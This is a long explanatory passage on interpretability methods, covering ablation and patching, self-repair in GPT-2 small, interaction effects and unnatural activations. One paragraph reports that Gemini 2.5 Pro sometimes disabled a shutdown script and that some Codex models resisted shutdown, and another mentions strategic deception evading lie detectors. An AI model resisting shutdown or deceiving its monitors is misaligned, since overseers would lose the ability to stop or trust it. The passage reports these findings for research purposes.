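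In this framework, an explanation is a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that researchers fit to a network so that it answers certain questions about the network. The researchers choose three things:

- **Queries:** a set of causal questions, with a distribution $\mu$ that gives each one a weight. One query might be what the model will output if H's activation comes from a different prompt.
- **Admissible explanations:** a class $\mathcal{E}$ of candidates, such as all subsets of the attention heads.
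- **Error measure:** a function $D$ that compares the explanation's answer with the network's.

The error of an explanation $e$ is then its average error over the queries:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\,[\,D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\,]$$

Here $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the inputs of interest, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the correct answer to query $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer. The best explanation is the one in $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest error $L_\mu$. Several familiar scores are special cases. For example, if the queries are interchange interventions and each answer is either right or wrong, $L_\mu$ is one minus the interchange intervention accuracy.

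Suppose H moves the landmark, and a researcher tries 100 swaps between ordinary landmark prompts. The stories "H moves the city" and "H moves the landmark" both predict every result, so each has an error of 0. She then adds 100 swaps from "city of" prompts into "country of" prompts, for which the two stories make different predictions. The city story is wrong on all the new swaps, so its error over the full 200 rises to 0.5, while the landmark story's error stays at 0.

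The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. The examples here are again about H:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or uncorrected multiple tests | H looks important on one set of 50 prompts but not on another |
| Misspecification | Even the best admissible explanation fits badly | The researcher considers only single heads, but the behaviour depends on ten heads together |
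| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The city story and the landmark story predict every swap tried |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A classifier can read the landmark from H's activation, and the researcher concludes that the model uses it |

Larger samples and statistical corrections reduce estimation error. Researchers can detect misspecification by reporting the error of the best explanation they found. They can detect much of the mismatch problem by running the same analysis on a control network that lacks the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, because better statistics cannot remove it. Researchers can reduce it by adding queries on which the remaining explanations disagree.

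On this account, a patching result supports an explanation only for the kinds of intervention that researchers tested. The "Mary and John" circuit does well when every other head is mean-ablated, but badly on some of the knockouts that the greedy search found. A pragmatist would report both results and ask which interventions' effects the explanation predicts, and how accurately. They would not ask whether the 26 heads are the real circuit, or whether GPT-2 small really runs the three-step algorithm.

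On this view, some explanations are still better than others. Once researchers have fixed the queries, the class of explanations and the error measure, the network determines which explanation has the lowest error. Researchers can still choose queries that favour the explanation they prefer, and the framework guards against this only by requiring them to report their choice. Realists can use the framework too, because finding the true algorithm requires evidence that rules out its rivals.

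### Whether success will carry over

The main objection to pragmatism is that success on tested cases is no evidence about untested ones unless something explains why it should carry over. Taken literally, this is too strong. If researchers draw 200 swaps at random from a population, the results are good evidence about the rest of that population, just as a poll is evidence about people the pollster never called. But the results may be a poor guide to a different population.

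*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates English into Spanish. The model has to choose a gender for "the doctor", and one neuron makes it choose the masculine "el". Suppose that in the available data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" then predict the same activations and are equally useful. But the first explanation would mean that the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias, and the second would not. The two explanations make different predictions only about sentences missing from the data, such as ones about women who are doctors.

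Joshi and colleagues argue that pragmatists therefore assume what they hoped to do without, because success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) that fail on new kinds of data.

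*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares some practical fixes to repairing software by toggling relevant-sounding settings until it works again. People who repair software this way have no idea when it will next break, and would have a better chance of predicting the failure if they understood the cause.

Pragmatists can answer that held-out tests measure whether success carries over to new cases. In the translation example, a few sentences about women who are doctors would distinguish the two explanations. Google DeepMind tells researchers to keep asking what happens on a different distribution. It warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

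The team has also changed course when such tests contradicted its expectations. It had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into parts that people can often interpret, would perform better on new kinds of data. It had a plausible account of why they should, but held-out tests showed that they mostly did not, and this was one reason the team gave the method a lower priority. Joshi and colleagues draw a different lesson from similar failures. They say that the training data had not determined which features should generalise, and that an analysis of identifiability would have made the failure predictable.

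Held-out tests work only for cases that researchers can sample, and Google DeepMind is ultimately concerned with future models, which nobody can test yet. Its work on shutdown illustrates the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. Palisade, another research group, found in follow-up work that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

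Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector raises no error when it stops working, and they recommend monitoring such tools continuously on live data. Monitoring helps, but it detects a failure only after it has happened. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that starts giving rude answers, but it is much less acceptable for a model that could do serious harm the first time a safeguard fails.

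When nobody can run the test in advance, researchers need some account of why a method works. Gao concedes that a complete account may be impossible, and adds that every existing interpretability method scores zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise. But a partial account can be enough. To predict what the translation model's neuron will do on sentences about women who are doctors, a researcher needs to know whether it responds to profession or to gender, but need not understand most of the rest of the network.

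## Does the size of an effect measure what a component contributes?

Suppose a network has two components, M and B, and each outputs 1 on some prompt. If the network's output is max(M, B), setting either component alone to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other component still outputs 1. If the network's output is min(M, B), setting either component alone to zero changes the output from 1 to 0.

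Neither result gives M's share of the output. The two effects add up to 0 in the first network and 2 in the second, but each network's output was 1. Effects match shares in a network that adds its components. If the output is M + B = 2, for example, removing either component lowers the output by 1.

The first arrangement is an OR structure, since either component is enough, and the second is an AND structure, since the output needs both. Heimersheim and Nanda's toy network had an OR version and an AND version. Real language models contain rough equivalents of each, and a researcher who sees only the effect of one ablation can't tell which structure produced it.

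### Two rocks and one bottle

The same problem arises in the philosophy of causation. On the simplest counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Neither rock was necessary, so the theory implies that neither broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the empty space. Suzy's rock clearly broke the bottle, but the theory implies that it didn't, because Billy's would have broken it anyway.

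Aaron Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* applies both cases to neural networks. Suppose that two neurons each raise the activation of a third, which levels off near some maximum. Either neuron alone can bring the third close to that maximum, so ablating just one hardly lowers the third's activation. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time will conclude that neither matters. Preemption is easier to detect because she can ablate the cause she has already found and search again, whereas in a case of overdetermination like this one, she has no first cause to start from.

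According to Mueller, however, nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and causes in neural networks usually add up at least partly, so each has some measurable effect. He still thinks researchers should worry about missing a few components, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and searches would then keep missing the same kinds.

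### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the first clear case in a language model when they removed all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small and its performance hardly dropped. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

A year later, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much ablating the layer lowers that logit. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected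 it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also disrupts later layers that use its output.

They found the reason by measuring every layer's direct effect again after each ablation. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one raise the top answer's score more. Several late MLPs normally lowered that score, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Both changes offset the loss of the ablated layer's contribution.

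Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

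Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

Part of self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from another head or MLP compensating. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains, including the other components' support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. They also found self-repair after ablating a head in a final layer, where no later component could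 have responded.

### Splitting an effect into two parts

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a general account of why effects depend on the rest of the network. Let $a$ be the clean prompt and $a'$ the corrupted one, and let $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ be a component's activations on them. Four runs of the network matter:

- $Y(a)$ is the output on the clean prompt.
- $Y(a')$ is the output on the corrupted prompt.
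- $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output on the clean prompt with the component's corrupted activation (noising).
- $Y(a', M(a))$ is the output on the corrupted prompt with the component's clean activation (denoising).

Noising measures the natural indirect effect, or NIE, and denoising measures the pure indirect effect, or PIE:

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

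Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction effect:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a').$$

So NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction effect is zero when switching the component's activation makes the same difference whichever prompt the rest of the network is processing. In the opening example, let M and B both be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Output | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a')$ | NIE | PIE | INT |
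|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(M, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| min(M, B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For max(M, B), the equation is 0 = 1 − 1. M can produce the whole output alone, but its interaction with B cancels that effect in the clean run. For min(M, B), M has no effect alone, so its entire effect comes from the interaction.

The equation holds for any network, because it is only arithmetic. How large the interaction gets is a separate question, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on it:

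$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, and $\delta_B$ is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component. The last factor measures how sharply the later computation $\Psi$ curves between the four runs. The interaction is zero if $\Psi$ is linear there, and it is small if the two prompts are nearly alike.

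Their experiments fit this pattern. They ranked GPT-2 small's heads by noising and by denoising, and measured the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly. On a grammar task where the prompts differ in one word, the correlation was 0.996. On the "Mary and John" task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15, so a head's rank on one measure was a poor predictor of its rank on the other.

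Choosing similar prompts makes the two measures agree, but it can also hide components. Swapping names, for example, would have hidden the induction heads in a noising search. Good performance on artificial benchmarks doesn't show that a method can handle interactions, either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 small transformers that other researchers had compiled from programs so that the right circuit was known in advance. In 99 of them, the interaction effect was practically zero for every component and prompt pair.

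### Heads that look important in only one direction

Four heads from the circuit show how much the choice of direction matters. The figures are average changes in the logit difference over 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names:

| Head | Role in the circuit | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
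| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |

Head 9.9 behaves roughly like M in max(M, B). It has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks only twelfth by noising, because the interaction cancels almost nine tenths of the effect. Head 9.6 has the second-largest denoising effect, but noising it raises the logit difference, which ranks it third from last. A researcher who relied on noising alone would class it among the most harmful heads in the model.

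Denoising does not give the true contribution. It almost completely misses heads 5.5 and 3.0, which behave like M in min(M, B). These heads help later heads avoid the repeated name, but the corrupted prompt has no repeated name. It normally doesn't contain "Mary" or "John" either, so redirecting the name movers' attention in that prompt gives them no "Mary" to copy.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The effect of patching out head 9.9 during ordinary task sentences is 0.294, while 2.575 measures how much of the clean behaviour the head can restore when the rest of the network is processing unrelated names. It is a mistake to report either as the amount that head 9.9 contributes.

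The same problem arises with whole groups of heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised all 26 heads of the circuit together, the logit difference fell by about 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they noised all 144 heads in the model. The drop was smaller with all heads noised on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The other 118 heads explain this. Noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been noised. They therefore help the model in the first case and favour the wrong name in the second, so the question of how much they contribute has two correct answers with opposite signs. The 4.75 can't be a share of the model's performance either, because GPT-2 small's average logit difference on this task is only about 3.6, and noising the circuit makes the model favour the wrong name.

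### Whether backup heads switch on

The usual account of self-repair is that backup components stay inactive until a main component fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use this account to search for backup heads. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the three name movers in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows.

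The method works well on the known circuit. It ranked a random backup head above a random other head about 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that uses only the intact network. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The backup heads were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to any damage of that size.

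They also tested whether the backup heads' response matters. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 on their prompts. When they then held the eight backup heads at their original outputs, so that the heads could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that changes in the backup heads keep the logit difference up.

It is much weaker evidence that the heads had been dormant. Before the removal, the eight together already added 0.57 directly to the logit difference, compared with 1.68 afterwards. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures for single heads also make the group look less like a set of backups. Four of the eight resemble name movers, and three of those four have about the same effect with or without the name movers. More than half of the total change across the eight heads comes from head 11.2, which normally lowers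 the logit difference (−0.36) but raises it (+0.24) once the name movers are gone.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) offers a different account of such changes. The researchers gave four language models true and false statements and asked for a verdict on each. In each model, one or two core neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of these neurons' signal in steps instead of simply ablating them. A dose of +1 leaves a core neuron at its normal activation, a dose of −1 gives it the activation from the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and a dose of 0 puts it halfway between.

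At each dose, they measured how much other parts of the network supported the right verdict. Most followed a nearly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

$E_r$ is the contribution of part $r$ at dose $\lambda$, and $\text{own}_r$ is the portion that does not depend on the core. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the part responds to the core's signal. A part with a negative slope works against the signal, and the researchers call it a counterweight, while a part with a positive slope is a relay that passes the signal on.

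One neuron in Gemma, a Google model, is a counterweight that could be mistaken for a backup. For true statements, its fitted contribution is $-0.33 - 0.73\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the dose. With the core intact ($\lambda = 1$), it contributes −1.06, which opposes the right verdict. It contributes −0.33 at a dose of 0 and +0.40 at a dose of −1. Someone who set the core neurons to the halfway point, a dose of 0, would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and might call this compensation, although the neuron would still be opposing the right verdict.

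Of the 81 parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Only 52 of these were counterweights, and 16 were relays, which make the loss worse. These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers chose parts whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

If a component switched on when the core failed, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. The researchers fitted straight lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The predictions were off by a median of 9% of each component's range. Curves predicted these points better than the straight lines did, so the result supports a gradual response more than an exactly linear one.

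The same test on GPT-2 small, with heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core, gave similar results. Seven of the ten later circuit heads within reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, had the steepest slope, seven times the next largest. Five of the other six were backup heads, including 11.2, and the sixth was the remaining name mover.

On this account, the counterweights respond to the core's signal in the same way before and after the ablation. The ablation changes the signal and doesn't switch the counterweights on. Similarly, when a cyclist stops pedalling and slows down, the drag on her falls, but we wouldn't say that the air had taken over from her legs. The analogy also has to cover counterweights that end up helping. At a dose of −1, the core's signal favours the wrong verdict, so a part that opposes it supports the right one.

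"Backup" is therefore a misleading name for such a component, because it describes what happens after an ablation and suggests a role in the intact network that the component may not have. Mueller's classification of backup heads as preemption also fits less well, because Billy's rock does nothing to the bottle in the original case, whereas a counterweight already affects the output. Gong and colleagues' own results are compatible with the newer account, since the backup heads' contribution grew steadily as they removed more of the name movers.

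The dose study doesn't show that real switching never happens. It covers one main task and a small test on GPT-2, and the researchers say it doesn't rule out a component that has almost no influence in the intact model and activates only after an ablation. Gong and colleagues prove that such a component is possible, and that it can be indistinguishable from a useless one by any measurement made on it alone in the intact network.

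### Why the same ablation gives different doses

The dose scale also helps explain why self-repair looked so noisy. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The halfway point is 3, so on the true statement an activation of 0 corresponds to a dose of −1.5, and zero ablation goes further than swapping in the value from the false statement. On the false statement, an activation of 0 is a dose of +1.5, so zero ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove.

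Other methods have the same problem. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 on prompts where the neuron's two activations are close together. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements leaves the signal roughly unchanged about half the time and reverses it the other half. Some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw between tokens may therefore have come from the ablation rather than from the model's response.

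This bears on Google DeepMind's complaint that self-repair prevents researchers from getting clean information from causal interventions. If most compensation is a steady response to a known change, researchers can measure it and allow for it, but not with only one ablation per component.

### What would settle a particular case

Patching in both directions is the test that takes the least compute. In the invented landmark example, noising head H lowered the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" by 1.4, and denoising it raised the difference by 4.2. The interaction effect is 1.4 − 4.2 = −2.8. H makes much less difference when the rest of the network is processing the Eiffel Tower prompt, perhaps because another head also carries information about the landmark.

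The sign of the interaction doesn't identify the other head, or even show that there is one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interaction effects in the three backup heads that barely respond to losing the name movers. Positive effects can also mislead, because they occur both in the heads that detect repetition, which work in series with the S-inhibition heads, and in the negative name movers, which do less harm when an S-inhibition head is missing. The AND and OR labels don't cover all of these relationships.

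Joint ablation can directly test whether head K can stand in for H. If it can, noising both should lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in a circuit for completing phrases such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. If the two MLPs had only worked in series, the joint effect would have been smaller than the sum, because ablating the first would already have removed the second's input.

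A researcher can then hold K at its clean output while noising H, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads. If the logit difference falls further than it did when K's output could change, the change in K was making up for part of the loss.

To find out how K responds to H, the researcher moves H's activation from its Eiffel Tower value to its Colosseum value in small steps and measures K's contribution at each one. If K's contribution changes steadily from the first step, K was already responding to H in the intact network. If it stays flat and then jumps, K does switch on. Comparing only H intact with H ablated can't distinguish these two cases. The intermediate steps may give H activations that no ordinary prompt produces, which is a separate reason for caution.

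A method called Neuron Shapley gives each component a single score by averaging over many combinations of ablations, but this discards the information that these tests provide. In the opening example, M would score one half in both networks, even though removing it does nothing in the max network and destroys the output in the min network.

Knowing which components to test together is harder. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have far more. Gong and colleagues' method avoids most of this testing, but someone must first supply the initial set of heads to remove. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues knew which three heads to knock out together because they already had a hypothesis about the name movers. Without such a hypothesis, a researcher can't conclude that a component does little just because ablating it has little effect.

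## Does an altered network show how the unaltered one works?

Researchers ablate and patch components to learn how the unaltered network works, but the results support conclusions about it only if the altered network still works in much the same way. An intervention can create activations that no input produces, and these may change the network's output through parts that don't affect it on ordinary inputs.

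### How interventions create unnatural activations

Activations can form an unnatural combination even when each one is natural. In the landmark experiment, a researcher pastes a head's output from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. Later layers then receive a signal about the Eiffel Tower from that head and signals about the Colosseum from the rest of the network. Perhaps no prompt would produce that combination.

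Patching only some of the numbers in an activation makes it harder to avoid creating unnatural activations. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the natural activations fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1 and is centred at zero, it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a patch that combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that patching enough pairs will produce such a point for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

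Grant and colleagues also compared natural and altered activations for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. With each method, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. They stress that this does not make the methods' findings wrong.

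### Different replacements, different results

Zhang and Nanda found in 2023 that reasonable ways of doing the same experiment often give different results, which suggests that interventions don't only reveal what was already in the network. They corrupted factual prompts for GPT-2 XL either by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings or by replacing the subject with a similar one. Then they restored the original MLP activations in groups of adjacent layers. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that MLPs in that region recall facts. With replaced subjects, the peak hardly stood out. The noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on the size of the group. On some arithmetic tasks, though, replacement gave the sharper result.

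The two methods also picked out different heads on the "Mary and John" task. With probability as the metric, adding noise detected one of the two duplicate token heads but none of the three name movers, while replacing the names detected one name mover but neither duplicate token head. The metric mattered too, since with replaced names the logit difference detected both negative name movers and probability detected only one. Probability is a poor metric for finding heads that oppose the right answer, because once the corruption brings the answer's probability close to zero, it can't fall much further.

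Noise may give odd results because it breaks the mechanism that researchers are using it to find. Zhang and Nanda offer tentative evidence of this from head 0.10, which normally attends from the second "John" to the first and helps the model. In the noise experiments, the head appeared to hurt performance, and they found that its usual attention pattern largely disappears when the embeddings are noisy.

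Tests of whole circuits are just as sensitive to how they are run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that such a test requires: how finely to divide the model, whether to alter components or connections, which replacement value to use, which token positions to alter, whether to remove the clean signal or restore it, and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. The same circuit could get very different faithfulness scores under different choices.

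Two tests that look equivalent can allow information to travel by different routes. If a researcher restores a circuit's clean activations during a corrupted run, the clean signal can leave the circuit's components through connections outside the circuit. If she instead corrupts every connection outside the circuit during a clean run, the clean signal can travel only through the circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform.

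Two scores can therefore differ without either being wrong. For example, mean ablation can leave the grammar in place, so the circuit has less to do than under zero ablation. A bigger problem arises when a replacement disrupts the network so badly that the score no longer reflects any task the network normally performs.

### When unnatural activations matter

Grant and colleagues give two examples of unnatural activations that do no harm. In the first, the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, and the patch adds a vector $v$ from the null space of $W$, which means that $Wv = 0$. The layer's output doesn't change, since $W(h + v) = Wh$. In the second, later layers respond only to whether a number is positive or negative. Changing it from 5 to 2 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

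Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim. A change in the null space doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it could affect a claim about what one weight contributes, because it changes individual products inside the multiplication.

Their example of a harmful case is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive:

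$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network chooses class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which turns on $u_1$, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which turns on $u_2$. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which turn on nothing. No natural activation turns on $u_3$.

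A researcher looking for the direction that separates the classes might subtract the average B activation from the average A activation, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and add the result to each B activation. The network now classifies both as A, so the intervention appears to succeed completely. The second B activation is classified as A through $u_1$, as a natural A activation is. But the first becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and its whole score of 0.5 comes from $u_3$, which plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

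Mean ablation can mislead because an average of natural activations may not behave like any of them. With the same numbers, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which turns on none of the units, so the network would put it in class B.

An unnatural activation can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. The network normally classifies the first B input as C only when the context value exceeds 1.25. After the patch, it does so when the value exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts below 0.75 would see the expected switch to A but miss this side effect.

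They propose training distributed alignment search with an added penalty for altered activations that are far from natural ones. In a language model, a small penalty brought altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In tests on artificial data, alignments trained with the penalty also transferred better to new classes. But the penalty pulls each activation towards an average of natural ones, and their example shows that an average can behave abnormally. They acknowledge that smaller departures reduce the risk of opening hidden routes but don't remove it, and that they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

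### How much damage any disturbance would do

Ablation removes information, but it also changes the residual stream, and the size of that change might itself cause the damage. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers. For each block, they compared ordinary mean ablation with a shuffled version. To make the shuffled version, they calculated the change that mean ablation would make, shuffled its numbers among the channels, and added the result to the stream. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but it has no particular relation to what the block computed.

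In the smallest version of MambaVision, which combines attention with another kind of layer called Mamba, the real and shuffled disturbances lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. Mean ablation of a single block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The difference between the real and shuffled disturbances, averaged over blocks, was only −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Where the disturbance entered mattered more. Changes of about the same relative size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one block and 0.08 at another.

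The shuffled control can detect a difference when there is one. In one layer of DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, real ablation reduced performance by up to 4.2 points more than the control. In another layer, the control reduced it by 10.1 points and real ablation by 1.4, so shuffling can itself do unusual damage. Kousar and Zia therefore tried a second control that keeps the size of every channel and flips the signs of about half of them. In MambaVision, it gave nearly the same result as shuffling.

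MambaVision's attention blocks do useful computation, but much of it is visible only when researchers ablate the blocks as a group. Ablating a single block does so little damage that there is little room for a large difference between that and a shuffled change. Relative to that damage, the content-specific part was about as large as in Swin-T, an attention-only classifier, though far smaller than in DeiT-Small. Removing all six attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, while shuffled changes to the same blocks lowered it by 7.8, even when Kousar and Zia kept the changes aligned with each other.

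Natural replacement values don't solve the problem by themselves. When Kousar and Zia replaced a block's output with the same block's output on another image, the damage was significantly greater than with mean ablation in seven of twelve blocks and significantly smaller in none. Two random activations usually differ from each other about √2 times as much as either differs from the average, so resampling changes the stream more. These results come from image classifiers, so they don't show how much of the damage in a language model has the same cause. But the control is easy to run, and without it a small drop in performance is weak evidence that the network needed the removed information.

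### A patch that uses the wrong route

Controls for size can't detect when a patch produces exactly the expected answer through an abnormal mechanism. Makelov and colleagues built a network of three hidden units to show how this can happen. On an input $x$, the hidden activations are $(x, 0, x)$. With output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, the output is $0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$.

The units appear to have clear roles. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output because its output weight is zero. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it never varies on ordinary inputs. The third carries the signal.

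Researchers often suspect that a network stores a variable in a direction, a fixed combination of units, and not in any single unit. To patch along a direction $v$ (a vector of length 1), they change how far the activation extends along $v$ and leave the rest alone. If $\Delta$ is the source activation minus the base activation, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (\Delta \cdot v)\,v.$$

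Take $x = 5$ as the source and $x = 1$ as the base, so that $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$. Patching along the third unit, (0, 0, 1), gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines only the first two units:

$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch changes the output exactly as replacing $x$ would, although the third unit still holds 1. The difference between the inputs at the disconnected unit, transferred by the patch, switches on the dormant unit.

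This works for every pair of inputs, so the direction would have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. But patching either unit alone leaves the output at 1, since patching the first gives (5, 0, 1) and patching the second gives (1, 0, 1). Replacing both units completely also gives (5, 0, 1), so patching the whole pair doesn't change the output, even though patching one direction within it appears to succeed.

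### The same effect in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect on the "Mary and John" task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the direction that best switched the signal when patched, both in this MLP's hidden units and in the residual stream just after layer 8.

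The researchers then had to split each direction into two parts. An MLP's hidden units affect the rest of the network only through a matrix of output weights. Layer 8's matrix turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the hidden space are in the matrix's null space and have no effect. The remaining dimensions form the row space. If a direction carries the signal on ordinary inputs, its effect should remain when researchers patch along only its row-space part. If the effect mostly disappears, the patch was relying on a difference between the prompts that lies in the null space and so never reaches the MLP's output.

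They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, with the aim of making the model choose the wrong one:

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
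| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
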